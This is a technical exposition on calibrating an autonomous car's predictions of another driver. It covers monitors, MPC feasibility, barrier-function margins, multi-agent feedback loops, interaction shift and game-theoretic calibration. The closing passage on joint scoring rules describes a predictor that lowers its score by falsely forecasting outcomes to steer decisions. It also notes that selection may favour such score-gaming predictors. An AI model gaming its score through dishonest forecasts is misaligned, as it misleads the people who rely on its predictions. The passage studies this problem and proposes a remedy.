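Widening can also hide jumpy predictions. The jittery estimator described earlier had a fluctuation ratio of 2.0. If the correction doubles the estimator's claimed variances, the fall in those variances also doubles, so the ratio drops to 1.0 even though the predictions jump as much as before.

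A's engineers should therefore run the calibration and revision tests on both the raw and the corrected predictions. They should also record the widening factor and limit it. One second before T, a good estimator reports a standard deviation of 1 metre and A's sharpness clause allows up to 1.25 metres, so the correction may widen the region by at most a quarter. If more widening is needed, the engineers should repair the estimator.

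### When an alarm may be cleared

Engineers should not clear an alarm just because the encounter has ended. In the Phoenix case, a second Waymo car touched the same towed pickup minutes after the first. Engineers also should not clear an alarm just because the evidence against the estimator has shrunk, since this can happen when a bias changes direction, as it did in the wind forecasts at Schwerin.

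If the cause was temporary and outside the specified conditions, such as thick fog, A can resume normal driving when visibility is back above 150 metres. The controller also has to hand over at a safe moment. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) returns control to the main controller once the system enters a region where switching can't destabilise it, instead of after a fixed waiting time. This assumes that the system's state is known, so A first needs reliable estimates of its own position and speed.

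After a repair, the engineers need new evidence that the estimator works. A can collect it while the fallback is driving, because the estimator can keep predicting where B will be. But drivers may behave differently around a car that waits, so some of the evidence has to come from cautious crossings. By the earlier rule, after 59 independent encounters without a miss, the engineers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Even an estimator with correct variances would pass this test only 6% of the time with regions of two standard deviations, but about 85% of the time with regions of three. A can therefore return to service with regions of three standard deviations and narrow them as evidence accumulates.

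Each restart of the monitor adds another chance of a false alarm. If the specification allows a 1% chance of a false alarm over the whole release, the engineers can set the first alarm level at 200 and double it after each restart. The chances are then at most 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to at most 1%.

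## How revised predictions disturb plans and spread between agents

A revised prediction can make A's planned manoeuvre unsafe when it is too late to use the fallback. A's planner uses *model predictive control* (MPC). It computes a plan for the next few seconds, carries out the first step, and then replans from the latest predictions. A plan is *feasible* if it meets every safety limit. The planner is *recursively feasible* if having a feasible plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step.

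Engineers usually prove this by reusing the old plan. They drop the step that A has just carried out, keep the rest and add a harmless last step, such as staying stopped. This plan met the safety limits under the old predictions, so it is still feasible if every plan that was safe under the old predictions is also safe under the new ones. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) states that planning with its own controller stays feasible if it is feasible at the start and each new uncertainty set lies inside the previous one.

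### A narrower region can still block the plan

In the junction example, suppose that A's planner allows for two standard deviations on either side of each prediction, and that A can cross safely if B is no further than 54.5 metres along its road at T. A still needs 15 metres to stop.

| Time before T | Region for B at T | Is crossing feasible? | A's distance from B's lane | Is stopping feasible? |
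|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 42 to 58 m | no | 36 m | yes |
| 3 s | 49 to 61 m | no | 26 m | yes |
| 2 s | 46 to 54 m | yes | 16 m | yes |
| 1 s | 51 to 55 m | no | 6 m | no |

Two seconds before T, A can choose either plan and decides to cross. One second later it has no feasible plan. The last region is half as wide as the one before, but it extends a metre further along the road, so the remaining plan no longer meets the limit. B actually reaches 52.5 metres, so crossing would have been safe, but A doesn't have that information when it has to act.

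This can happen even with a good estimator. When a correct Gaussian estimator's standard deviation falls from 2 metres to 1, its revision has a standard deviation of 1.73 metres. The new region extends past the old one on the far side when the revision exceeds 2 × (2 − 1) = 2 metres, which happens 12% of the time. The calibrated but jittery estimator described earlier reports standard deviations of 2.55 and 1.87 metres for the same two predictions, which lowers the threshold to 2 × (2.55 − 1.87) = 1.36 metres. Its revision has a standard deviation of 2.83 metres and exceeds that threshold 32% of the time.

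A planner can guarantee nested regions by using worst cases. *OA-MPC* (2022), a method for robots that may meet hidden obstacles, computes every place an obstacle could reach. A new observation can only rule out some of those places, so the old plan stays safe. The drawback is that the regions can be very large. If B's speed could be anything from 0 to 20 metres per second, the region four seconds ahead is 80 metres long, and A would rarely cross.

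### Leaving room for the next jump

A *control barrier function* assigns each state a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The controller allows only actions that keep this number from falling below zero. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, compute the number from the estimator's mean and variance instead of the true state. They developed the method for a robot's estimate of its own position, but the same arithmetic works for A's estimate of B:

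h = 54.5 − mean − 2 × standard deviation.

Between measurements the estimate changes smoothly, and the controller can keep h from falling below zero. A measurement makes the estimate jump, which no action can prevent. Vahs and colleagues give the example of a drone just inside its safe set, where the estimate has a variance of 0.3 before a measurement and the sensor has a variance of 0.1. With a 1% limit on the risk of hitting a wall, the next measurement has a 9% chance of taking the estimate outside the set.

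Their remedy is to shrink the safe set in advance, so that h must be at least a margin γ instead of zero. To limit the chance of a bad jump to 1%, A needs

γ = 2.33 × 1.73 − 2 × (2 − 1) = 2.03 metres.

The first term is the jump that a correct estimator exceeds only 1% of the time. The second is the room that A gains because the region narrows. Two seconds before T, h is 54.5 − 50 − 4 = 0.5 metres, so A would not cross. It would brake while it still could, though the stop would be unnecessary.

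Vahs and colleagues tested this by simulating a robot steering around a round obstacle from 100 starting states. The robot collided once without the margin and never with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Two earlier methods each had three collisions. One of those methods, an MPC planner, sometimes found no feasible plan and had to relax its safety limit. In a corridor where the sensor quality changed, a real drone completed all 20 runs without a collision, although it took 5 to 10 seconds to edge around an obstacle. The margin depends on the claimed variances, so it is too small if the estimator is overconfident. It would also be too small for the jittery estimator, whose revisions are larger than the fall in its claimed variance implies.

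Another approach keeps using the old regions. Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees*, calibrate all the regions jointly, so that with 90% probability every region issued during a trip contains the outcome. A planned position then has to be safe under only one of the regions issued so far, so the old plan always remains allowed. In their simulation of a robot moving among three pedestrians, a planner that used only the newest region classified the destination as safe at the start but unsafe two steps later, which left it without a plan. Their planner always had one. In 973 of 1,000 test trips, every region contained the outcome.

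Under this rule A could keep crossing, because the region from two seconds before T ended at 54 metres. But A's last prediction, based on newer evidence, is 53 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. That implies a 6.7% chance that B is beyond 54.5 metres, more than the 2.3% that a limit of two standard deviations allows. The joint guarantee holds on average over trips, so it can be too optimistic on a trip where the new evidence contradicts the old region. The guarantee also assumes that the robot doesn't affect how the pedestrians move.

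*OcclusionCBF* (2026) also drops the nesting requirement. At each update, it requires only that a backup manoeuvre from the robot's actual state would still be safe under the new prediction. A would fail this test one second before T, so its planner has to check for a usable backup before A passes the last point where it can stop.

### A bound that grows with every new plan

Calafiore (2026), in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates*, allows for revisions when building a *tube*, a series of regions, one for each future step, that should contain the whole path of prediction errors. Calafiore requires each region to be large enough for the next one-step error and everything that may follow it. Suppose feedback halves any error at each step, and the region one step ahead extends 1 metre on either side. The region two steps ahead must then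 extend at least 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres on either side, and the next at least 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 metres. If the first error stays within its region, the rest of the plan, shifted by that error, is feasible at the next step.

The width comes from recorded errors. Calafiore scores each error path by its worst moment. With 2,500 paths, he excludes the 100 worst and makes the tube just wide enough for the next. He can then be 95% confident that a new path leaves the tube with probability at most ε = 0.0471. Because a plan can fail only if its errors leave the tube,

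Pr(any failure in T updates) ≤ T × ε.

After 22 updates this bound exceeds 1 and gives no information. A planner that updates ten times a second would reach that number in 2.2 seconds. Calafiore's controller had no failures in 40 simulated runs of 35 updates each. That result alone shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 7% of runs fail. For the bound to be 1% over one 35-update run, ε would have to be about 0.0003. By the earlier counting rule, that requires roughly 10,500 recorded paths, all inside the tube.

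A backup removes the factor T. The planner chooses its first step so that, even under the worst possible disturbance, the system reaches a state from which a simple controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If an error leaves the tube, that controller takes over. This guarantee requires a hard limit on the disturbance, which can't be derived from recorded errors. A can use braking as its backup until about two seconds before T. Once A has committed to crossing, it needs a worst-case limit on how far B can travel in the remaining time.

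Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, avoid the growing bound by making one probability statement about the whole run. Their robot plans against a set of models that, with high probability, contains the true dynamics throughout. This suits an unknown that stays fixed during the run, such as a payload's mass, but B's driver may change their mind halfway to the junction.

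### When each agent predicts the other

A wrong prediction can change what a vehicle does even when a feasible plan remains. In a simulation in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025), a robot following another vehicle wrongly predicted for ten planning steps that the vehicle ahead would brake at 1 metre per second squared. The robot slowed down because of this error, and anything behind it would have had to respond to the slowdown.

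An estimation error can grow if the first vehicle reacts to the second vehicle's response. Suppose A and B are driving side by side, and each tries to stay midway between the other vehicle and the edge of the road on its own side. A's estimator places B closer than it is, so A moves away. B then moves into the extra space. A now correctly detects B coming closer and moves further away.

Let a and b be the sideways shifts in the two plans, both measured in the direction in which A first moves. Each agent shifts its plan by a fraction g of any change in its prediction of the other:

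a = g(b + d)

b = ga.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a = g²a + gd, so

a = gd / (1 − g²).

With g = 0.5, A first moves 0.5d. B follows by 0.25d, A adds 0.125d, and the total settles at 0.67d.

| Response g | A's first shift | A's final shift | B's final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5d | 0.67d | 0.33d |
| 0.9 | 0.9d | 4.7d | 4.3d |
| 0.99 | 0.99d | 49.7d | 49.3d |

For an error of 20 centimetres and g = 0.9, A ends up shifted 95 centimetres to the side and B 85. As g approaches 1, the final shifts grow without limit, and at 1 or above the plans never settle.

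The same calculation for n agents has a stricter condition. If each agent shifts its plan by g times the sum of the changes it predicts in the others, a shift of 1 metre by everyone causes a further shift of g(n − 1) metres by everyone. The shifts die out only if

g < 1/(n − 1),

which is 0.25 for five agents. At g = 0.24, two agents would hardly notice the effect, because the first would shift its plan by 0.25d. With five agents, the first shifts by 1.4d and each of the others by about 1.2d, although only one of their predictions was wrong.

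### What the example assumes

The error d has to persist, as a bias does, to have this effect. If the next measurement corrects it, the disturbance is multiplied by g² each time it goes around the loop. With g = 0.9, the disturbance falls to a tenth of its original size after 11 rounds. Jitter has an intermediate effect. If both estimators make a fresh random error with standard deviation s at every update, the plans vary with a standard deviation of gs/√(1 − g²), or 2.1s at g = 0.9.

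The example also treats the responses as proportional and unlimited, whereas real vehicles run out of road or braking force. The direction of each response matters too. If A moves away when B comes closer, but B moves back when A moves away, the responses partly cancel out and A's final shift is gd/(1 + g²), about half of d at g = 0.9. If each of n agents responds to the average change in the others instead of the sum, the limit returns to g < 1 for any n.

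In this example, delay slows the build-up but doesn't change the final shift. With g = 0.9, if A has time for only three moves during an encounter, the shift reaches 2.2d instead of the final 4.7d. When delays are long, short tests can therefore understate the shift that would build up on a long stretch of road.

Damping means that an agent moves only part of the way to its new preferred plan at each update. This stops plans from swinging back and forth, but not from moving ever further in one direction. Suppose five agents replan at the same moment, each with a response of 0.3 to the changes it predicts in the other four. If each moves in the opposite direction to those changes, a shift that they all share is multiplied by −4 × 0.3 = −1.2 in every round, so the swings grow. Moving only halfway changes the factor to 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the swings soon die out. If the agents instead move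 in the same direction as the changes, moving halfway gives a factor of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, so the shift still grows every round.

It is more effective for B to commit to a plan by announcing it and keeping to it. B's response is then zero, so A shifts by only gd, or 0.9d instead of 4.7d. Halving both agents' responses from 0.9 to 0.45 also works, cutting A's final shift to 0.56d, but it makes A react less to real changes too.

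Engineers can measure g before deployment by adding a known error to one prediction and recording how far the plan moves. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning in Dense Highway Traffic* (2023) does something similar in simulation, adding random errors of adjustable size to its predictions of surrounding vehicles to study how the errors affect the planner.

### Twenty predictions among five agents

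Each of five agents predicts the other four, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 predictions. If each has a 1% chance of missing, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%.

For ten agents, which make 90 predictions, the chance of at least one miss is 60%. The figure for five agents is lower if misses tend to happen together, and it can never exceed 20 × 1% = 20%. When the agents are strongly coupled, an error in any of the 20 predictions can change all five plans, so a 1% limit for each prediction doesn't give a 1% limit for the group.

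As with the regions for B's whole path, engineers can guarantee a 1% limit for the group by dividing it among the predictions, which leaves 0.05% for each. If the errors are Gaussian, each region then extends 3.48 standard deviations on either side instead of 2.58. By the earlier counting rule, confirming the 0.05% limit takes about 6,000 independent cases without a miss.

The chance of at least one jump also grows with the number of predictions. In the last update before T, a correct estimator's new region had a 12% chance of extending past the old one on the side that mattered. If 20 independent predictions each had that chance, at least one new region would extend past its old one on that side 93% of the time.

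### Holding agents to their announced plans

Robots on the same team can share their plans instead of guessing one another's. This removes much of the original error, but the loop remains because each robot may respond to plans that the others are about to change. Beerwerth, Kloock and Alrifaee (2024), in *Synchronization-Based Cooperative Distributed Model Predictive Control*, point out that agents that plan simultaneously while predicting one another can produce inconsistent plans that break safety limits. In their method, which they demonstrated on small-scale vehicles, each agent computes its plan, all agents synchronise their predicted states, and the two steps repeat. *Stability and Robustness of Distributed Suboptimal Model Predictive Control* (2022) reports a simulation in which more rounds of communication per time step substantially reduced violations of the distance limits between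 robots. Extra rounds help only if the plans converge, and they take time that a fast vehicle may not have.

Even plans that robots have exchanged can be wrong by the time the robots carry them out. *A Distributed Multi-Vehicle Coordination Algorithm for Navigation in Tight Environments* (2020) derives an upper limit on this error for its algorithm. The error would be zero if one central computer chose all the plans together.

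Other methods limit how far an agent may depart from what it has announced. In the simplest version, each robot stays within a fixed distance of a reference path, and the others leave room for that distance. *Parallelized Robust Distributed Model Predictive Control* (2021) and *A Consistency Constraint-Based Approach to Coupled State Constraints* (2022) simulate robots that stay inside a box extending 0.125 units to either side of the path. A corner of the box is 0.177 units from the centre, so when two robots have to stay close together, the maximum separation they can plan for is reduced by 0.35 units. In *Using AoI Forecasts in Communicating and Robust Distributed Model-Predictive Control* (2021), agents send limits on how far their later control inputs may differ from the announced ones, and their neighbours plan for any input within those limits.

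Such a limit also caps the total drift in the side-by-side example if the reference path stays fixed. But if agents announce new plans at every step, they can drift sideways by up to the limit each time.

The most detailed experiment is in *Distributed Model Predictive Control with Connectivity-based Contracts* (Geurts, Saccani and colleagues, 2026). The robots have to stay within radio range of one another (1.25 metres) while moving to separate targets. At every step, neighbouring robots exchange the remaining parts of their previous plans. For each future moment, two linked robots draw a circle centred on the midpoint between their planned positions. Its diameter is the radio range minus a 5-centimetre buffer, so the robots stay in range if both stay inside it. A robot with several links has to stay inside all its circles, and the area where they overlap is its *contract*.

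Suppose two robots announce positions 1 metre apart. Their circle is centred midway between them and has a radius of 0.6 metres, so each may move up to 0.1 metres further out without coordinating with the other. The leftover plan always lies inside the new contract, which restores the usual proof of recursive feasibility. The robots also have collision-avoidance contracts based on the same principle.

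Geurts and colleagues simulated seven robots in 31 runs among obstacles. The network broke apart in every run without the radio contracts and in none with them. A planner that handled all the robots jointly also kept the network together, but it typically took 219 milliseconds to find a solution, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the contract method, and the robots needed a new plan every 40 milliseconds. When the joint planner stopped early to save time, the network broke apart in 4 runs and robots came too close to something in 6. The network also stayed connected in tests with seven miniature cars.

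The contract is safe only if the 5-centimetre buffer covers communication delays, model errors and each robot's error about its own position. In the tests with real cars, the positions came from a motion-capture system, which is much more accurate than a car's own sensors on a road. The method also doesn't cover messages that arrive too late for the planning step that needs them.

Contracts also help with the counting problem. If each of five agents keeps to its contract with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that any of them breaks it is 4.9% instead of 18%, because each agent's four neighbours all rely on the same contract. But A can use this only with vehicles that have agreed to a contract, and B's human driver has not.

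## Keeping predictions calibrated when the predicted agent reacts

B's driver responds to what A does, so any record of B's behaviour depends on how A was driving. Suppose A's engineers fitted its prediction regions while A ran cautious software that braked early. A new release crosses more readily, and other drivers respond by braking, speeding up or hesitating in ways that the old recordings don't contain. This is an *interaction shift*, a change in another agent's behaviour caused by one's own actions or predictions.

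If the recorded errors had a standard deviation of 1 metre, the 95% region extends 1.96 metres on either side of the prediction. If drivers' reactions to the new release raise the standard deviation to 1.5 metres, the edge of the region is 1.96/1.5 = 1.31 standard deviations from the prediction, and the region covers 81% of outcomes. The miss rate rises from 5% to 19%, even though the sensors, the estimator and the road are the same.

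Language models have a related problem when they see other agents' answers. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated sets of answers to contain the right one 90% of the time when a model answered alone. That rate fell to 74% when the model saw other agents agree on a wrong answer.

### From region to plan to behaviour and back

Refitting the region to errors recorded after the release changes the errors again, because the new region leads A to a new plan and B reacts differently to that plan.

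Suppose A's planner uses a region with a half-width of r metres, and that covering 95% of the resulting errors would take a half-width of

T(r) = 3 − 0.5r.

The slope is negative because A keeps its distance when the region is wide, so drivers hardly react to it. When the region is narrow, A passes close to them and they react more. A starts with a half-width of r = 4 metres. A half-width of T(4) = 1 metre would cover 95% of the recorded errors, so the engineers shrink the region to that size. A now drives closer to other cars, and 95% coverage requires T(1) = 2.5 metres. If the errors are Gaussian with mean zero, the 1-metre region covers only 57% of them. Further refits give half-widths of 2.5, 1.75 and 2.125 metres, and the half-width slowly settles at 2 metres, where the region covers 95% of the errors that occur when A uses it. If the slope were steeper than −1, the swings would grow.

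Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add an allowance for the reaction before they deploy the new region. Let q be the half-width that the latest errors call for, and let κ be an upper limit on how much that figure can change for each metre of change in the region. The new region then has to satisfy

r_new ≥ q + κ × |r_new − r_old|.

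When q is smaller than r_old, the smallest solution is

r_new = (q + κ × r_old) / (1 + κ).

With κ = 0.5, A's first refit gives (1 + 0.5 × 4)/1.5 = 2 metres, which is just wide enough. In the last row of the table, drivers are more sensitive than the engineers assumed, with T(r) = 3.6 − 0.8r.

| Refit | Assumed κ | True sensitivity | New half-width | Half-width needed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
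| Latest errors only | – | 0.5 | 1.0 m | 2.5 m | 57% |
| With allowance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 m | 2.0 m | 95% |
| With allowance | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 m | 2.3 m | 82% |

The guarantee therefore depends on κ, which is the product of two sensitivities. One is how far A's plan moves when the region changes, which A's engineers can calculate. The other is how far B's path moves when A's plan changes, which depends on B's driver. The method also needs a starting region known to be safe, and the proof that the updates settle requires κ to be below 1/3.

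### What the trials found and what they cost

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car that had to stay 0.8 away from a pedestrian, who moved away from it. They deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction, aimed for 90% coverage, and used 1,000 runs for each update. With the allowance, coverage stayed on target while the region's radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78. When they refitted to the latest errors only, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. A fixed radius of about 0.54 gave the car a more efficient route, but coverage also fell to nearly zero.

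The allowance made much less difference among drones. One drone flew past five others, with 200 runs per update, and there were no collisions with any method. The five had learned to fly among drones that avoid collisions, so a change in one drone's plan hardly changed their behaviour. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, but κ was 0.6 in this study, too high for the convergence proof to apply.

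The number of runs matters because every update needs fresh data under the current software. To be 95% confident of the coverage, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fit the region to a miss rate stricter than the target α:

α − √(ln 20 / 2n),

where n is the number of runs. For a 5% target, this is negative until n reaches 600, so with fewer runs the method can't give a finite region. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, use an exact binomial calculation, which needs only 59 runs for the same target. That is the number the earlier counting rule gives for a 5% limit.

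Cherenson and Panagou extend the method to teams of robots. They treat each mission as one case because errors within a team are usually related. Each class of robot gets one score per mission, such as the largest error of any robot in the class. In a simulation, three light drones and three heavy ones carried a load together, with 500 missions in each of five updates. Coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones against a target of 90%, so the margins were wider than necessary. The team's designers could derive the sensitivity limits, 0.11 and 0.32, from the drones' controllers and assumed limits on the force errors, but nobody can derive such a limit for human drivers.

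One way to estimate people's reactions is to simulate them. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, do this while the robot is moving:

1. Predict where people will go and plan a path as if the predictions were exact.
2. Simulate how people would react to that path.
3. Fit the regions to the prediction errors in the simulation.
4. Plan again with those regions, and repeat from step 2.

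With ten simulated people, coverage over the next 1.25 seconds was 93%, compared with 85% for fixed regions calibrated on people walking without a robot. All the methods exceeded the guaranteed minimum of 75%. The better coverage didn't make the robot safer. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 of 100 runs, compared with 99 with fixed regions.

The paper's guarantee against collisions assumes that the repeated planning converges. Even then, the guaranteed probability of avoiding a collision falls by 5 percentage points for each person at each predicted step. With ten people and five steps, the total reduction is 250 points, so the guarantee is uninformative. The trial is also a weak test of simulation errors, because the same rules controlled the people in the robot's internal simulation and in the test. Huang and colleagues think this is why one round of replanning worked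 as well as ten. Real pedestrians may react differently from simulated ones, in which case the prediction regions will be calibrated to the wrong reactions.

*CoCoNav* (2026) instead recalibrates from real outcomes as they arrive. It compares each delayed error with the region in force when the robot made the prediction, so later changes to the region don't distort the score. This method doesn't need a model of people's reactions, but A can learn about a new reaction only after its predictions have started to miss.

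### Assuming a limit on the total change

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that estimates the probability that a team of agents will meet its specification, which can include requirements such as staying in communication. The monitor predicts the agents' paths without modeling their reactions, then calculates a score that is positive if the team meets the specification and larger when it does so by a wider margin. It uses past prediction errors to determine how far the real score could fall below the predicted one.

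Those errors come from a simulator or another design-time source, and Zhao and colleagues assume a limit on the statistical distance between that source and the deployed system. One such distance is the *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is at most 0.03, a region that misses 2% of the time in the simulator misses at most 5% of the time in deployment.

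The method thus covers any cause of change, including interaction. In one example, a drone in a swarm deliberately departs from the common strategy. But the allowance quickly becomes too large. When A's error standard deviation rises from 1 metre to 1.5, the total variation distance is about 0.19, and an engineer who knows only this distance can't justify any finite 95% region from the old data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is often not known exactly, and suggest treating it as a setting that makes the monitor more or less cautious. For A, it would be better to base this setting on a measured change in drivers' behaviour after each release than on a guess.

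### Why more caution is not always safer

When A doesn't know how B will react, it can widen the region to be safer, but in a crowd, wide regions can leave a robot with nowhere to go. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this as the *freezing robot problem* in 2010. *TASC* (2026) attributes it to planners that don't model how people make room for the robot. Such a planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

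Better predictions don't always help a robot pass between people. Suppose the robot and the people each have a radius of 0.4 metres, and the robot plans to pass midway between two people whose centres are 3 metres apart. It will be 1.5 metres from each centre and needs at least 0.8, which leaves 0.7 metres for prediction error. A prediction region with a radius of 1 metre around each person blocks the gap, but a more accurate predictor could shrink the regions enough to open it. If the two centres are only 1.5 metres apart, the robot will be 0.75 metres from each, so the gap is blocked even with a perfect prediction of where the people would walk if they ignored the robot. In practice people usually step aside, so Trautman and Krause argued that the robot has to predict its own movement and theirs together.

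*Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026) infers how cooperative each pedestrian is and adjusts how far ahead the robot plans. In *HiCrowd* (2026), the robot joins a stream of people going its way. It froze less often than the robots it was compared with, both among people who reacted to it and among recorded pedestrians who couldn't. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report tests at densities beyond those used in development, so it is unclear how far their results carry over.

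How the simulated people behave also affects the results. In the benchmark used by *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), people avoid one another but ignore the robot. This stops an aggressive robot from scoring well by forcing people aside, but it means the benchmark can't reveal an interaction shift.

In one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons, an adaptive method covered 96% of outcomes and theirs covered 90%, but the adaptive method's robot took 12.95 seconds to reach its goal instead of 11.33. Wide regions can also weaken the safety guarantee. Huang and colleagues warn that regions can become so wide that the planner finds no feasible path. The robot then follows its last feasible plan, and the guarantee for that plan runs out after 1.25 seconds.

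A larger safety margin can even push a system toward the unsafe region. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a controller must keep x above zero. Its model assumes that a positive input raises x, but in reality it lowers x. During calibration the input was always negative, so x rose and every run was safe. The model's errors in those runs then set the safety margin. With this margin, the controller has to apply a large positive input when x is near zero, which drives x below zero, and a larger margin makes that input larger still. The example has no second agent, but A would have the same problem if its model assumed that slowing down makes B more predictable, while real drivers respond to a hesitating car in more varied ways.

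Other drivers may also learn that A gives way. Suppose they wait for A in 40% of encounters at first, but in only 10% after months of seeing it stop. A's old predictor still gives a 40% chance that B will wait, which is now too high, and A relies on that estimate when it crosses. After retraining, A will expect drivers to go, so it will stop even more often and give them even less reason to wait. Simulated people who follow fixed rules can't learn that A gives way, so engineers would have to look for this change in road data by tracking how often drivers wait for A in the months after a release.

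### What calibrated players can and cannot learn

Game theorists have studied what happens when two agents repeatedly predict each other and act on their predictions. In a simple version of the junction, A and B each choose to go or wait. An agent gets 1 if it goes while the other waits, 0 if it waits, and −10 if both go and crash.

A *correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of joint choices in which neither player could do better by departing from its part. For example, a traffic light that shows green to driver A and red to driver B half the time, and the reverse otherwise, creates one because each driver does best by obeying it. Foster and Vohra proved in 1997 that players don't need a signal like the traffic light. If each makes calibrated forecasts of the other and always chooses the best response to its forecast, the frequencies of their joint choices approach the set of correlated equilibria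 over time.

To see why, take all the encounters in which A forecast a 5% chance that B would go. A's best response is to go, since 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 is more than 0. Because A is calibrated, B did go in 5% of these encounters, so going was the best choice against B's actual behaviour. The same is true for every other forecast that led A to go, so going was the best choice across all the encounters in which A went. Applying this argument to both players and both choices gives the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

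The theorem assumes repeated play, a fixed set of choices and players who always choose the best response. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. In one equilibrium, A always waits and B always goes, so both forecasts are perfect but A never crosses. In another, each goes at random in 1 of 11 encounters. Each correctly forecasts this and is indifferent between going and waiting, since 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0. They crash on average once in 121 encounters. A monitor that tests only calibration would accept both equilibria, so A's specification needs its separate limits on risk and on how often A fails to cross.

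Calibration is easier than knowing what the other agent will do next. Foster and the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some games, perfectly rational players who are unsure of each other's payoffs can't learn to predict each other, even approximately. Consider a game in which one player wins if both pick the same side of a coin and the other wins if they differ. If the first player thinks heads is more likely, it plays heads for certain. A second player who foresees this plays tails, which makes the first player's prediction wrong. Both players could predict correctly only if each randomised in exactly the proportions that make the other indifferent between heads and tails. Those proportions depend on the other's payoffs, which neither player knows.

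A forecaster in this game could say 50% every time and be calibrated on average, even though the other player's next move was nearly certain each time. Some of A's errors may therefore remain after any amount of retraining, and the absence of coverage alarms doesn't prove that A has an accurate model of B. But the result concerns players with opposed interests. Two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, which usually makes them easier to predict.

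A car's movement reveals its forecasts. If A starts to cross, B can tell that A expects it to wait. Foster and Hart note that only a forecaster that randomises can guarantee ordinary calibration, and that randomising doesn't help if the other agent sees the forecast before it acts. Suppose B goes whenever A forecasts less than a 50% chance that B will go, and waits otherwise. If A alternates between 49% and 51%, B goes every time A forecasts 49% and never when A forecasts 51%.

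*Smooth calibration* is a weaker requirement that pools nearby forecasts. In this example the average forecast is 50%, and B goes half the time, so the pooled error is zero. In a 2018 paper, Foster and Hart showed that a forecaster with finite memory and no randomness can guarantee smooth calibration even when its forecasts are public. If all players use such forecasts and respond to them gradually, then in almost all periods they play close to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Their later work on calibeating uses continuous calibration, a similar notion that a forecaster can also guarantee without randomness.

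A can't easily meet the condition that players respond gradually, because it either enters the junction or doesn't. If A enters whenever its forecast is below 50%, then in the example above it enters every time B does. A monitor that pools the 49% and 51% forecasts would report no error, so the monitor has to score forecasts below A's decision threshold separately from those above it.

### Predictions that make themselves true

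A prediction can also come true because the predictor acts on it. If A predicts that B will wait and therefore goes first, B has to wait. The prediction was right, but A never learns whether B would have waited anyway.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives an example from an intensive care unit. A certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying, or 20% with extra care, and the unit gives extra care when the predicted risk is above 70%. No forecast can be right, because 90% of the patients die if the predicted risk is 70% or less, and 20% die if it is higher. A predictor that minimises its expected Brier score will forecast exactly 70%, so these patients won't get the extra care they need. The expected score is then (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, compared with more than 0.41 for any forecast that triggers extra care.

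The unit could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but it can check only the forecast for the option it chooses. An honest predictor puts the risk of death at 20% with extra care and 90% without, so the unit gives extra care, and the expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the predictor claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the unit withholds it, and the honest forecast of 90% has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The predictor gets a better (lower) score by lying because deaths are more predictable without extra care.

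A's predictor could acquire a similar bias without anyone intending it. Hudson points out that selection can favour such predictors even when the training method doesn't. If developers keep the version with the smallest prediction errors on the road, they may end up with one whose predictions lead A to cut in front of other cars, because a car that has had to stop is easy to predict.

Hudson's remedy is to score at least two predictors against each other. Each receives its own score for the option actually chosen, minus the average score of the others. A predictor then gains nothing by steering the unit towards a more predictable option, because that improves every predictor's score equally. Suppose one predictor falsely forecasts 95% for extra care and the other truthfully forecasts 20%. The unit believes the more favourable forecast and gives extra care. The false forecast has an expected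 Brier score (lower is better) of 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.72 and the truthful one 0.16, so the false forecast scores worse by 0.56.

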